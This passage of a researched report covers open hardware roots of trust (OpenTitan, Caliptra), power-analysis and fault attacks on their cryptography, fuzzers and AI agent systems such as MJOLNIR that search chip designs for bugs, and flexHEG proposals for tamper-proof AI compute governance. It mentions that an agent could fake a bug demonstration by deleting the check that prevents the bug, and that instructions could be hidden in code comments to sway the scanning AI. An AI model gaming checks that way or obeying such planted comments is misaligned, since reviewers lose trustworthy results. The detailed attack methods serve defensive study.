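The random-number source matters most for cryptography. OpenTitan's open circuits test the source's output for obvious failures, such as a stuck bit. But a dishonest supplier could build a source that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key only the supplier knows. The output would look random, and the supplier could predict all of it. Nuvoton also controls most of the settings that turn on the physical countermeasures, according to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*.

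Converting RTL to gates can accidentally break masking, which works only if the chip keeps a secret's shares apart and processes them in a strict order. An ordinary design tool may rearrange this seemingly redundant logic to save space and thereby combine the shares. OpenTitan's designers insert barriers to prevent this and check the gates with CocoAlma, an open-source program. But an outsider who runs CocoAlma normally checks gates produced by a free tool, which are not necessarily the ones Nuvoton manufactured.

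A buyer can check the finished product only by inspecting the silicon, which is difficult and usually destroys the chip. A buyer also needs some care to find the right design to read, since the project's main documentation now describes Earl Grey 2.

Google says a company can also manufacture OpenTitan itself. The company would still need analogue and memory blocks, which are usually proprietary, and Rizzo estimates that sending a design to the factory costs tens of millions of dollars. Nearly everyone else who uses OpenTitan has to trust that Nuvoton or another manufacturer has built what the public files describe.

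## Caliptra, an open security block shared by data-centre chips

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers build into a larger chip, such as a CPU, a GPU or a storage controller. OpenTitan's Earl Grey, by contrast, is a finished chip that goes onto a circuit board. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022 at the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, now hosts the code.

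A root of trust outside the chip it protects communicates over wires on the board, where an attacker can fit an interposer. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the project's main specification, gives this as a reason to put the root of trust inside the chip. The founders also wanted the same basic functions in every chip, because cloud companies buy parts from many suppliers, each with its own security design.

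Anyone can contribute code or use the design for free. According to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so three of them can overrule the fourth.

### How a chip boots with Caliptra

Caliptra gives the chip an identity, records what it boots and signs reports about it. In the simpler of its two arrangements, passive mode, the surrounding chip does the booting:

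1. At power-on, the chip's own ROM and Caliptra's ROM start. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the device's secret from the fuses, derives the first identity key and erases the secret.
2. The chip's ROM waits until Caliptra is ready. If it needs to load other code or security settings before Caliptra's firmware, it must first give Caliptra their measurements. Caliptra's ROM can hold eight. A chip that needs a ninth has to disable attestation until the next cold reset.
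3. The chip's ROM passes Caliptra its firmware. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures, hashes the firmware and starts it.
4. Each later stage on the chip checks the next one and gives Caliptra its hash before running it.
5. Caliptra signs the collected measurements when a verifier asks for them.

The rest of the chip communicates with Caliptra through a mailbox, a piece of shared memory with a lock. The sender takes the lock, writes a command and its data, and waits for Caliptra to process them. Other software on the chip can't read the keys through the mailbox. Caliptra's own firmware can't read the most important ones either, since it only tells the cryptographic circuits which stored key to use. The specification assumes that an attacker trying to get these keys may already control that firmware.

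Caliptra derives its keys much as DICE does, but also lets the owner guard against someone having copied the device's secret before delivery. The owner can burn up to two random 16-byte values into fuses, which gives the device a new identity that the thief cannot calculate. The owner has to register this identity over a connection the thief can't intercept, because the thief could still use the old identity to vouch for a fake new one.

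Version 2.0 introduced subsystem mode, which adds a second processor for the chipmaker's own firmware and gives Caliptra control of the boot. A component outside the chip, typically the server's BMC, streams in the firmware, and Caliptra authorises each piece before it runs. A compromised BMC could withhold the firmware, but Caliptra would reject an altered version.

### What version 2.1 added

Microsoft presented version 2.1 of Caliptra on 14 October 2025. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, describes the version's main addition, L.O.C.K., which manages the keys of self-encrypting drives. Microsoft developed it with Google and the storage companies Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. L.O.C.K. isolates the keys in hardware and lets a drive prove it has erased them. Version 2.1 also added ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, and the SHA-3 hash function,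 according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*.

(Bryankel also lists streaming boot, but he is comparing version 2.1 with 1.0. The project's roadmap puts streaming boot in 2.0.)

The complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them in the cryptographic circuits and key storage.

### Which products contain it

It is hard to name a product on sale that contains Caliptra, because the sources cited here offer plans and marketing claims without confirming that a particular CPU or GPU has shipped with it. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming to put it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. In October 2024, AMD wrote about integrating it into its product range. A year later, Bryankel claimed "broad adoption" but named no product. Axiado, which makes security processors for servers, advertises its own integration.

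The project's trademark rules may eventually make this clearer. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a manufacturer must pass an audit before it can claim that a product uses Caliptra.

### What each chipmaker has to add

CHIPS Alliance asks companies to use the reference code unmodified, but the code is not a complete chip. The specification leaves five things to the integrator, the company that builds Caliptra into its product:

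| Left to the integrator | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Blocks from the chip factory, such as memories and fuses | An attacker reads secrets out of badly shielded fuses |
| Analogue parts, such as a source of random noise | Keys become predictable |
| Physical countermeasures | A voltage glitch skips a signature check |
| Testing and setup after manufacture | Someone copies a device's secret or installs it in two devices |
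| Certification | Nobody independent evaluates the finished chip |

Caliptra's threat model includes power analysis and fault injection as long as the attacker leaves the chip's package closed. The specification strongly recommends countermeasures but does not require them, so two chips with identical Caliptra code may differ greatly in how well they resist fault injection.

Integrators can also make mistakes when connecting Caliptra to the rest of the chip. In passive mode, Caliptra depends on the surrounding chip to report what it loads. If the chip's ROM loads a file that opens a debugging port and doesn't report it, Caliptra will sign an incomplete list of what was loaded, and the signature will still be valid. The specification's threat table includes a chip that sends false measurements, but the mitigation is left blank.

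Caliptra's own parts have been hard to connect safely. Adams Bridge, its circuit for post-quantum cryptography, checks ML-DSA signatures. To make glitch attacks harder, it returns a 64-byte value instead of yes or no, and the firmware compares this value with the first 64 bytes of the signature. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, found that the circuit returns 64 zero bytes when it rejects a malformed signature early. An attacker could therefore make the two values match by submitting a malformed signature that begins with 64 zero bytes.

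The firmware developers had added a check for this in March 2025, but the hardware documentation didn't mention that one was necessary. Anyone who followed the documentation and used the circuit with their own firmware could have built a signature verifier that accepts forgeries. Saarinen (2025), in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, reports that the project agreed to document the need for the check after he raised the problem. He suspects that an attacker could glitch the new check too, but the firmware was too unfinished for him to try.

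### Reviews, and a flaw in every chip at once

NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra's ROM and firmware before the release of version 1.0. Its goals included checking whether measurements could silently disappear from a report and whether the defences against faults were sound. The RTL was not explicitly in scope, and the reviewers used an outdated specification for one interface. The review also predates subsystem mode and Adams Bridge, so it provides little evidence about version 2.1.

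CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides list Caliptra's RTL, ROM and firmware as audited under S.A.F.E., OCP's security review programme. Bryankel adds that outside firms use mathematical proof tools on each release, and that the project publishes its tests and coverage results. But a S.A.F.E. review has no pass mark, according to the page *Open Compute Project* by Tetrel, an approved reviewer. NCC Group, another approved reviewer, says the device's vendor decides whether to publish the short report, but must publish it to claim the programme's endorsement. A customer should therefore read the report itself and check that it covers the finished chip.

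A shared design makes good reviews cheaper, since AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA can all benefit from the same review. Chipmakers can share fixes too, so when the developers corrected the all-zero problem, each company could use the same patch instead of discovering the problem for itself. But each company still has to sign and distribute an update for its own chips, and until it does, attackers can use the public patch to find the flaw.

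Flaws spread the same way, as Infineon's did. If a server's CPU, GPU and drives all use Caliptra, one flaw could compromise all of them. A firmware update might fix it, but if the flaw is in the ROM or RTL, several companies will have chips with the same unfixable flaw.

### A power-analysis attack on Adams Bridge

A team at Microsoft designed Adams Bridge. Its first version handled only ML-DSA, and Caliptra 2.1 added ML-KEM. The designers' paper, *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026), reports 61 microseconds for one attempt at an ML-DSA signature. ML-DSA discards any signature that might reveal something about the key and tries again, so a signature takes about four attempts on average.

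The core of an ML-DSA signature is

`z = y + c·s`

Here s is part of the private key, y is a one-time secret that hides it, and c is a challenge calculated partly from the message. The signature reveals z and c. All of these consist of polynomials with 256 coefficients. To multiply two polynomials quickly, the chip first applies the number theoretic transform (NTT), which reduces the work to 256 separate multiplications modulo q = 8,380,417. This separation also helps an attacker, who can guess one transformed coefficient of s at a time, with only about 8.4 million possibilities for each.

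Merve Karabulut and Reza Azarderakhsh of Florida Atlantic University attacked this multiplication in an early version of Adams Bridge from October 2024. They loaded the design onto a programmable chip and recorded its power use while it signed different messages. (Merve Karabulut is not Emre Karabulut, one of the circuit's designers.)

A register uses more power when more of its bits change. If it starts at zero, the number of changes equals the number of 1s in the value it receives. Take a made-up secret coefficient of 5 and three known challenge values:

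| Challenge | 1s in the product if the secret is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

If the power readings follow the pattern 2, 4, 3, the secret can't be 3. But 5 and 10 give the same pattern, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh eliminated false matches by also measuring the next step, in which the chip splits the product into pieces and adds them to calculate the remainder modulo q.

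The attack needed 10,000 recordings, or traces, compared with 66,000 or more for earlier attacks of this type on similar hardware. It was easier because of a safety feature in Caliptra, which clears the circuit's registers between operations so that no secrets remain in them. The attackers therefore knew that the first multiplication always started from zero.

In the abstract of *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh write that an adversary can extract the secret keys, but their results show them recovering individual coefficients, of which this part of the key has 1,792. They also argue that adding fresh randomness to each signature would have disrupted the attack. That seems doubtful, because every finished signature contains the data needed to calculate its challenge.

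An attacker would need physical access to a real chip and a way to make it sign thousands of different messages. The paper suggests supplying different firmware each time so that Caliptra issues a new certificate. But Caliptra's own firmware needs valid signatures, so an attacker can't simply create 10,000 versions of it. Requesting attestation reports might work better.

### Masking part of the calculation

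The version they attacked had no protection against power analysis and wasn't documented as having any. The designers have since added masking, which splits a secret into random shares. For example, modulo 17, the chip can store the secret 5 as 12 and 10, because 12 + 10 = 22 = 17 + 5.

The chip chooses new shares each time, so the power used to process either share alone reveals nothing about the secret, 5. To multiply the secret by the public number 3, the chip multiplies each share by 3 and gets 2 and 13 modulo 17. Their sum is 15, the correct answer. Other steps in ML-DSA are much harder to mask because they mix the shares or need a different way of splitting the secret.

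Adams Bridge masks the multiplication and the first stage of the inverse NTT, which converts the result back. In the later stages, it only shuffles the order of the operations. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, in *Adam’s Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, report a sixfold area overhead and 37% more time for an ML-DSA signature. They compared traces from fixed and random inputs and found no significant difference in the multiplication or the inverse NTT after a million traces, a hundred times as many as the attack used.

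Saarinen ran a similar test on simulated traces of version 1.0. The usual threshold for leakage is a score of 4.5, and he measured 185.5 at the step where the chip unpacks the stored private key without masking. This doesn't contradict the designers' result, because they tested the operations they had masked and he tested the whole signing process. He did not recover a key, and he thinks the circuit may be protected in practice because it is fast and moves so many bits at once that an attacker learns little about any one of them.

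The shuffling is also weaker than a full shuffle, because the circuit picks a random starting point and then follows a fixed order. With four operations, for example, this gives four possible orders instead of 24. Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, calculate that the real circuit has 64 possible orders per stage, compared with about 2^296 for a full shuffle.

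Iskander and Kirah also found leakage in simulations of the masked round, but their measurements included an unmasked stage, so the masking may not be at fault. Earlier versions of their paper reported that this round passed, and they have since withdrawn several other claims. Nobody has yet published a way of extracting a complete key from a Caliptra chip. Still, a company whose customers face attackers with physical access should test its own silicon rather than rely on the million-trace result.

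### When the algorithm itself needs replacing

Saarinen points out that Adams Bridge can't be reprogrammed. It supports only the strongest version of each algorithm that NIST has standardised, ML-DSA-87 and ML-KEM-1024. The US National Security Agency accepts only these versions for national security systems. Its rules apply to most new products from January 2027, which partly explains the hurry to build the algorithms into chips.

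If someone found a serious weakness in ML-DSA, Caliptra's firmware could run a replacement on its small general-purpose processor, but the replacement would be slower and need its own protection against power analysis. The ROM's check of the first firmware could not change. OpenTitan's coprocessor for this kind of arithmetic runs programs instead of a fixed sequence of operations, so its developers can add algorithms later if the hardware is fast enough.

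Caliptra's main safeguard against the failure of one algorithm is to require two signatures of different kinds on its firmware, one from ECDSA and one from ML-DSA:

| What the attacker can forge | ECDSA check | ML-DSA check | Does the firmware run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECDSA only, with a quantum computer | Passes | Fails | No |
| ML-DSA only, through new mathematics or a bug | Fails | Passes | No |
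| Both | Passes | Passes | Yes |

The ECDSA check would also have stopped firmware with the all-zero ML-DSA signature. Saarinen notes that French and German security agencies recommend this kind of combination. Caliptra also puts both signatures on its certificates, but there the remote verifier has to check both, because a verifier that accepts either signature is only as safe as the weaker algorithm.

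Signing with two algorithms doesn't help if the signer stores both private keys together and a thief takes them both, or if a glitch makes the ROM skip the decision that follows the two signature checks.

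## AI agents and fuzzers searching open chip designs for flaws

Anyone can read a published chip design, whether to fix its flaws or exploit them. Finding those flaws used to take scarce experts a long time, so few people tried for either purpose. Software now does part of the work: fuzzers run huge numbers of random or semi-random inputs and check for wrong results, and AI agents read the source code. Whether this makes a public design safer or more dangerous depends mostly on who searches it first and how much of the design they can still change.

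### GhostWrite, a flaw found without source code

RISC-V is an open instruction set, so any company may build a processor that runs it, but most of these processors have closed designs. In August 2024, researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, disclosed GhostWrite, a flaw in the C910 processor from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access* lists laptops, a games console and rented cloud servers among the affected devices.

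*RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas et al., 2025) describes the fuzzer that found GhostWrite. An instruction given the same inputs should produce the same result on every RISC-V processor that supports it. The fuzzer generates short instruction sequences, favouring instructions that ordinary software rarely uses, runs them on several processors and flags any disagreement. In *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024), team leader Michael Schwarz compares the method to typing 0000 into five hotel safes and seeing one open.

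In one test, five processors ran an instruction that stores data at an address where the program had no memory:

| Processor | Result |
| --- | --- |
| T-Head C906 | Memory-access error |
| T-Head C908, SiFive U54, SiFive U74 | Illegal-instruction error |
| T-Head C910 | No error |

The C910 had stored one byte directly at a physical address. Programs normally use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones while checking that the program has permission. The faulty instruction belongs to a version of RISC-V's vector extension (instructions that process many numbers at once) that the C910 does not support. Instead of rejecting the instruction, the C910 runs it without the translation or the permission check.

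Any program can therefore change any byte in the machine's memory. The researchers altered the Linux function that returns the current user's ID to always return 0, the administrator's ID. An ordinary user could then become administrator in under a second.

Intel and AMD can use a microcode update to change how a faulty instruction behaves. These RISC-V processors have no equivalent, so the only fix is to turn off the whole vector extension, which makes the C910 reject the instruction. Linux has done this since version 6.14. Without the extension, copying memory on the C910 is up to 33% slower, and filling memory is up to 8% slower. The researchers could not measure the slowdown for a whole system, because no Linux distribution used the vector extension in its kernel or standard libraries.

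GhostWrite is weak evidence against open chip designs. T-Head had published the C910's source code without the vector extension, which contained the flaw, so no one could have found it by reading that code. The fuzzer needed only the chips and found the flaw within a second.

A flaw in T-Head's C906 is a better test because it is in the chip's published source. Three ordinary instructions in a row freeze the processor, and nobody can turn off the extension responsible. Thomas and colleagues ran Cascade, a fuzzer that simulates a chip from its RTL, on both published designs for comparison. After 14 days on 64 processor cores, it had missed the freeze because it does not generate T-Head's own instructions. Cascade simulated 26 instructions a second on the C910 design, whereas the new fuzzer reached 59,000 a second on real hardware.

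### Bugs that don't cause a crash

A fuzzer needs some sign that a result is wrong, such as a crash or a mismatch with another processor or a reference model. *GoldenFuzz* (2025), for example, reports a processor that ignored a setting for byte order in memory, which the RISC-V specification defines exactly. An attacker could use that flaw to corrupt the tables that separate programs' memory.

The rules that matter most in a root of trust are often specific to one project. For example, Caliptra's firmware handles more than 100 mailbox commands from the surrounding chip and reserves some for privileged callers. Some commands include an address that Caliptra will read from or write to on the caller's behalf.

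Version 2.1.0 of Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privilege or the memory address. An unprivileged program could therefore have Caliptra access memory that it could not reach itself. The bug did not corrupt the firmware's own memory, so a tool that detects bugs only through crashes could easily miss it. Someone reading the code would also need to know which callers Caliptra is supposed to trust in order to spot it.

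OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10. According to the entry, the flaw definitely allows denial of service, and any worse effect depends on how a chipmaker has connected Caliptra. An early prototype of MJOLNIR, a system of AI agents for finding such bugs, found the flaw.

### How MJOLNIR searches a project

MacDonald and colleagues presented the finished system in November 2026. Four of the five did the work while at Google, which helped found both Caliptra and OpenTitan. MJOLNIR gives its agents a threat model of at most 90 lines for each project, then works in stages:

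1. A "Project Expert" agent surveys the documentation and code. It summarises the boot stages, the trust boundaries and any deliberate oddities, such as OpenTitan's repeated checks, which look like redundant code. The other agents can put questions to it later.
2. A separate auditor agent examines each source file and can search the rest of the project for related code.
3. Another agent merges reports that have the same cause.
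4. A reviewer agent tries to reject each remaining report. If it cannot find some piece of code, it must assume that the code is safe. To rate a bug as exploitable, it has to give a step-by-step argument from the source.
5. A further agent tries to demonstrate the bug by writing a test that runs in the project's own tools. The reviewer then inspects the test and its output.

For a bug like the one in Caliptra's mailbox, the auditor would notice a command with no privilege check and ask which callers can send it. The reviewer would look for a check elsewhere, perhaps in the code that receives all commands. If the reviewer found none, the test would send the command from an unprivileged caller to Caliptra's software model to determine whether the firmware accepted it.

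An agent could also appear to prove a bug by deleting the check that prevents it. MJOLNIR compares the code before and after, and accepts a demonstration only if the agent ran it and changed only test code. The reviewer also rejects tests that replace the code in question with a stand-in. If a test fails to trigger a suspected bug, the code may still be flawed, because some real bugs cannot be triggered in these tools.

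### What the scans found

MacDonald and colleagues tested MJOLNIR most thoroughly on Caliptra's runtime firmware, which handles mailbox commands. They ran it three times with each of three AI models. For comparison, they gave the same code to a single agent with a general security prompt. Caliptra's maintainers then judged the reports without knowing which system had produced them.

| System | Reports left per scan | Judged real | Cost per scan |
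| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MJOLNIR with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 24 of 24 | $180 |
| MJOLNIR with Gemini 4 Argon | 23 | 10 of 12 sampled | $31 |
| MJOLNIR with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | $8 |
| Most accurate single agent, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 11 of 14 | $3.50 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash costs less per token than Gemini 4 Argon, but it cost more per scan because it read over five times as much text.

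The researchers also scanned five other targets once each with Gemini 3.8 Flash, for $39 to $146 each. Maintainers confirmed 27 more bugs: nine in other Caliptra firmware, three in OpenTitan's first updatable boot stage, five in the RTL of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, and ten in OpenPRoT. MJOLNIR reproduced all five RTL bugs in simulation.

OpenPRoT, which CHIPS Alliance launched in 2025, is open firmware for the chip that checks the firmware of a server's other components before letting them start. In one arrangement, this chip sits between a component and its flash memory and intercepts writes to that memory. OpenPRoT's *Introduction* presents the project as a way to avoid dependence on one supplier and let outsiders look for back doors. The project's specification is still a draft.

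Together the scans produced 64 confirmed, previously unknown security-relevant bugs, but this total counts some bugs more than once because the researchers did not remove duplicates between scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware. Their approximate matching reduced the 24 reports from Gemini 3.8 Flash to 16 distinct problems, so the real total is probably below 60.

These numbers don't show how many bugs MJOLNIR misses. To estimate that, the researchers scanned an older release of Caliptra's core firmware that contained 34 security-relevant bugs that developers later fixed. All the fixes came after the training cutoffs of the two models used, so they should not be in the models' training data.

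| Type of known bug | Total | MJOLNIR, 3.8 Flash | Best single agent, 3.8 Flash | MJOLNIR, 4 Argon | Best single agent, 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published vulnerabilities | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Other security bugs | 22 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Missing extra protections | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 |

One of the five published vulnerabilities is the mailbox flaw that MJOLNIR's prototype had found. Even the best scan missed half of these bugs. A single agent with Gemini 4 Argon found more of these bugs than MJOLNIR did with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the stronger model made more difference than the elaborate pipeline.

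### Disputed labels and dismissed bugs

The maintainers often disagreed about what counted as a bug. On the 56 reports that at least two of them judged, they agreed 51% of the time. Their agreement score was −0.04, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. One reviewer mostly asked whether an attacker could exploit the problem by itself, while another also counted missing safeguards.

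MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputes themselves by checking the source code, and decided that 20 of the reports were real. Without the disputed reports, MJOLNIR with Gemini 3.8 Flash still scores 18 out of 18, but this is a small sample.

The sceptical reviewer also discards real bugs. In the test on known bugs, Gemini 3.8 Flash's auditors found 18 of the 34, but its review stages then dismissed eight of those 18. *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes one of the dismissed bugs, a way around secure boot in Caliptra's ROM. During an update, the ROM could check firmware in memory outside Caliptra and then load it from there without making sure that the memory was in the protected area. An attacker who already controlled the chip's management firmware could swap the code between the check and the load, and attestation would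 still report the hash of the original code. Gemini 4 Argon found this flaw and did not dismiss it in review.

Repeated scans give different results. MJOLNIR reported 25 distinct problems over five scans of the runtime firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sixteen of them appeared in only one scan, and three appeared in all five.

None of the tests ran on a physical chip. The firmware tests use software models, and the RTL tests simulate single modules instead of the whole chip. MJOLNIR can detect that a defence against voltage glitches is missing, but it cannot demonstrate such a glitch.

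An attacker also can't necessarily use a confirmed bug. The researchers count as a bug any missing safeguard that the project's threat model requires, even if exploiting it would take a separate physical attack. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a Caliptra flaw, found by both Gemini models, in which permission to open one device's debugging port works on another device. Its severity score is only 1.8 out of 10 because the attacker first needs access to the manufacturer's signing service.

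*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in NVDLA, NVIDIA's open design for an AI accelerator. AI agents simulated 31 requests to a module that receives configuration commands. The module accepted all of them without checking the sender's privilege and passed 30 on to other parts of the accelerator. The paper does not claim that products containing NVDLA are exploitable, since the surrounding chip may block untrusted senders before they reach this module.

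MacDonald and colleagues are withholding details of the new bugs until the projects have fixed them, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the 64 bugs are or whether the five in OpenTitan's RTL affect the chips in Chromebooks.

### Planted bugs and hardware code written by AI

In Hack@DAC, a contest at a chip-design conference, organisers plant bugs in a chip design and contestants look for them. Researchers also use these designs to test AI, because they can count how many of the planted bugs a system misses. They can't do this with real code, since nobody knows how many bugs it contains.

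A high score may not carry over to new designs, though. MacDonald and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *AttackonCTF*, which showed that language models can find planted bugs by comparing versions instead of reasoning about security. Suppose the original design has a line that blocks writes to a locked register, and the contest version omits it. A model that has the original, or memorized it in training, can find the missing line without analyzing what the lock protects. This method doesn't work for undiscovered bugs in real designs, because there is no correct version to compare with.

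MacDonald and colleagues want a test that uses newly planted bugs in root-of-trust code. When they tried to create one, the AI models often refused to write new vulnerabilities, though they rarely refused to find or demonstrate existing ones.

AI models now write hardware code too, and there is less evidence about whether that code is secure. The HardSecBench benchmark tests models' awareness of security when they generate hardware code. The usual functional tests are a poor substitute for security tests because they mainly check that permitted operations work. A generated circuit can pass all of them and still let any caller change a protected register.

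AI may be more useful for repairs. Hasan and colleagues describe a study in which a group of language models proposed better fixes for a set of hardware security bugs than earlier automatic tools did. They warn that models still hallucinate, and want engineers to use simulation or mathematical proof to check everything the models produce.

### Whether openness favours attack or defence

An attacker can run the same scans as the maintainers, because MJOLNIR is public, works with ordinary commercial models, and is cheap to run. Each scan finds different bugs, so an attacker who runs one more scan than the maintainers did may find a bug they missed. If that bug is in the ROM or RTL of a chip already on sale, the maintainers can't remove it.

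Attackers can also read the fixes. MacDonald and colleagues compiled their list of 34 known bugs by reviewing 295 public changes to Caliptra's code, and only five of those bugs had a published advisory. Some of the others concerned unfinished features or extra safeguards, but a chipmaker that watches only for advisories could miss a fix that an attacker has already studied.

The defenders' main advantage is that they can search before anyone manufactures the chip, when a fix is just an edit. Three root-of-trust projects now run MJOLNIR on proposed code changes, and it scanned more than 800 of them in four months. (This brings a new risk, because a malicious contributor could hide instructions to the AI in the code's comments. MacDonald and colleagues therefore want people to keep reviewing the changes too.)

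Keeping a design closed slows attackers down, as the long search behind EUCLEAK showed, but GhostWrite shows that the delay can be very short. Secrecy also let the EUCLEAK flaw and AMD's faulty microcode check go unnoticed for years.

A closed vendor could get much of the benefit by scanning its own code in private, if necessary with a model that runs on its own computers. This is probably the best argument against publishing, because the vendor can look for flaws without giving attackers the source. But customers would have to take the vendor's word that it had looked properly and fixed what it found. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Gaps In Open Source Hardware And AI*, an older panel discussion, Joe Kiniry of the research company Galois said that most of his customers would reject such a promise.

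Publishing a chip design seems to favour defenders while the design is still changing, but to favour attackers once it is in silicon and the maintainers have stopped looking for flaws. On the same panel, Mike Borza of the chip-design software company Synopsys pointed out that open source adds no insight unless people examine it, and that companies often take the code without supporting further security work. AI has greatly reduced the effort this examination takes, but someone still has to judge the reports, and even Caliptra's maintainers often disagreed about them.

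## Proposals for AI chips that enforce rules against their owner

A root of trust normally protects a device's owner from thieves and malware. Confidential computing also protects customers from the owner of the server they rent, though vendors don't claim to stop most physical attacks. Some researchers and lawmakers now want AI chips to prove to outsiders where they are or what they have computed, and perhaps to block certain work, even if the owner objects. That owner might be a smuggler, a large company or a government, and can practise attacks on as many chips as it is willing to destroy.

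*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, sets out the most ambitious proposal, known as flexHEG. Suppose two rival states agree to limit the size of AI training runs. Each wants proof that the other is complying, but neither wants foreign inspectors to see how it trains its models. Under flexHEG, hardware in each data centre would check compliance and release only a signed answer.

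### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

A flexHEG device has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the AI chip, checks its work against a set of rules and signs statements about it. The secure enclosure is a casing around the chip and the processor that protects them from tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which encrypts whatever goes out.

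How strong the enclosure has to be depends on whether the owner minds getting caught. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes tamper-evident enclosures for owners who would cheat only in secret. These could use seals and cameras like those inspectors use for nuclear material. Someone might defeat one seal, but would have trouble defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed.

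A broken seal won't deter an owner who is ready to break the agreement openly, so the enclosure has to destroy the chip before the owner can remove the rules. It could contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when somebody cuts it, and a battery to keep the sensors running when the power is off. A cut would trigger a surge from a capacitor, or permanently alter thousands of tiny fuses that the chip needs in order to work. Petrie and Aarne also consider nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

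Security modules for cryptographic keys already have enclosures of this kind, but an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or coolant through. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably break the best enclosures available today. They can't estimate the cost per chip of doing so, which matters a great deal if the owner has to open thousands of them.

The rules can change, but a new version takes effect only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. With five states and a threshold of three, any three can impose or block a rule. Raising the threshold to four makes it harder to impose a rule, but then any two states can block a security patch.

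An owner could refuse to install an update. To prevent this, the chip could require a licence that expires after, say, three months and specifies the oldest version of the rules still allowed. The guarantee processor stops the chip if there is no valid licence. The licence can arrive on a disk, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. However, the owner can still ignore a new rule until the current licence expires.

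A flexHEG device could also verify claims without enforcing rules. For example, it could verify that a model scored below some level on a test of dangerous capabilities, or that the model's weights can only go to approved devices. The simplest claim about training is how much computation it took.

### Counting the operations in a training run

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a rough guide to its capabilities, and European and American regulations have set thresholds based on it. A developer could understate the number by describing one large run as several small ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore want each guarantee processor to keep a log of every chip whose work could have influenced its data.

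Each chip starts with an empty memory and a count of zero. When it sends data to another chip, it sends its log too. The receiver adds any chips it did not have in its own log, and for the others keeps the higher number. Here is an example with two chips, A and B:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A performs 4 units of work | A: 4 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 3 units | A: 4 | A: 4, B: 3 |
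| A performs 2 more units | A: 6 | A: 4, B: 3 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 6, B: 3 | A: 4, B: 3 |

A's log adds up to 9, which is correct. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 7 to its own 6 and get 13, counting its first 4 units twice. A log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

When the developer exports the finished model, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the log. It could also sign only the statement that the total is below an agreed limit, which gives away less about the model. The owner could try to cheat at every stage:

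| Step | Possible cheat | Proposed defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start with empty memory | Cut the power too briefly to erase old results | A longer power cut |
| Count the chip's operations | Feed the guarantee processor false readings | Compare several measurements and recompute samples |
| Exchange logs | Route data around the guarantee processor, or keep computing after the log has gone out | Encrypted connections, and a reserve added to the count in advance |
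| Admit outside data | Disguise an earlier run's results as training data | Audits or long delays |
| Sign the total | Extract the key and sign a false total | An enclosure that erases the key |

Recomputing samples works well for detecting false results. If 1% of the results are false and the guarantee processor rechecks 500 at random, it has about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of missing all the false ones. But an owner who wants a lower operation count would rather hide operations than falsify their results. To catch that, the guarantee processor has to read all of the AI chip's memory, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake what it reads.

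Outside data is harder to control because training requires it. An auditor could inspect samples of the data and sign its hash, or the device could accept only data whose hash was published months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months (Petrie and Aarne say 30). This would be a serious obstacle in a race between states, but it would also inconvenience honest developers who want to train on recent news.

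The signature is the most dangerous point of failure. Someone with a key stolen from one device, as in TEE.fail, could certify a small total for a model trained on ordinary chips. The owner would need to open only one enclosure, unless the verifier also required signatures from the other chips in the log.

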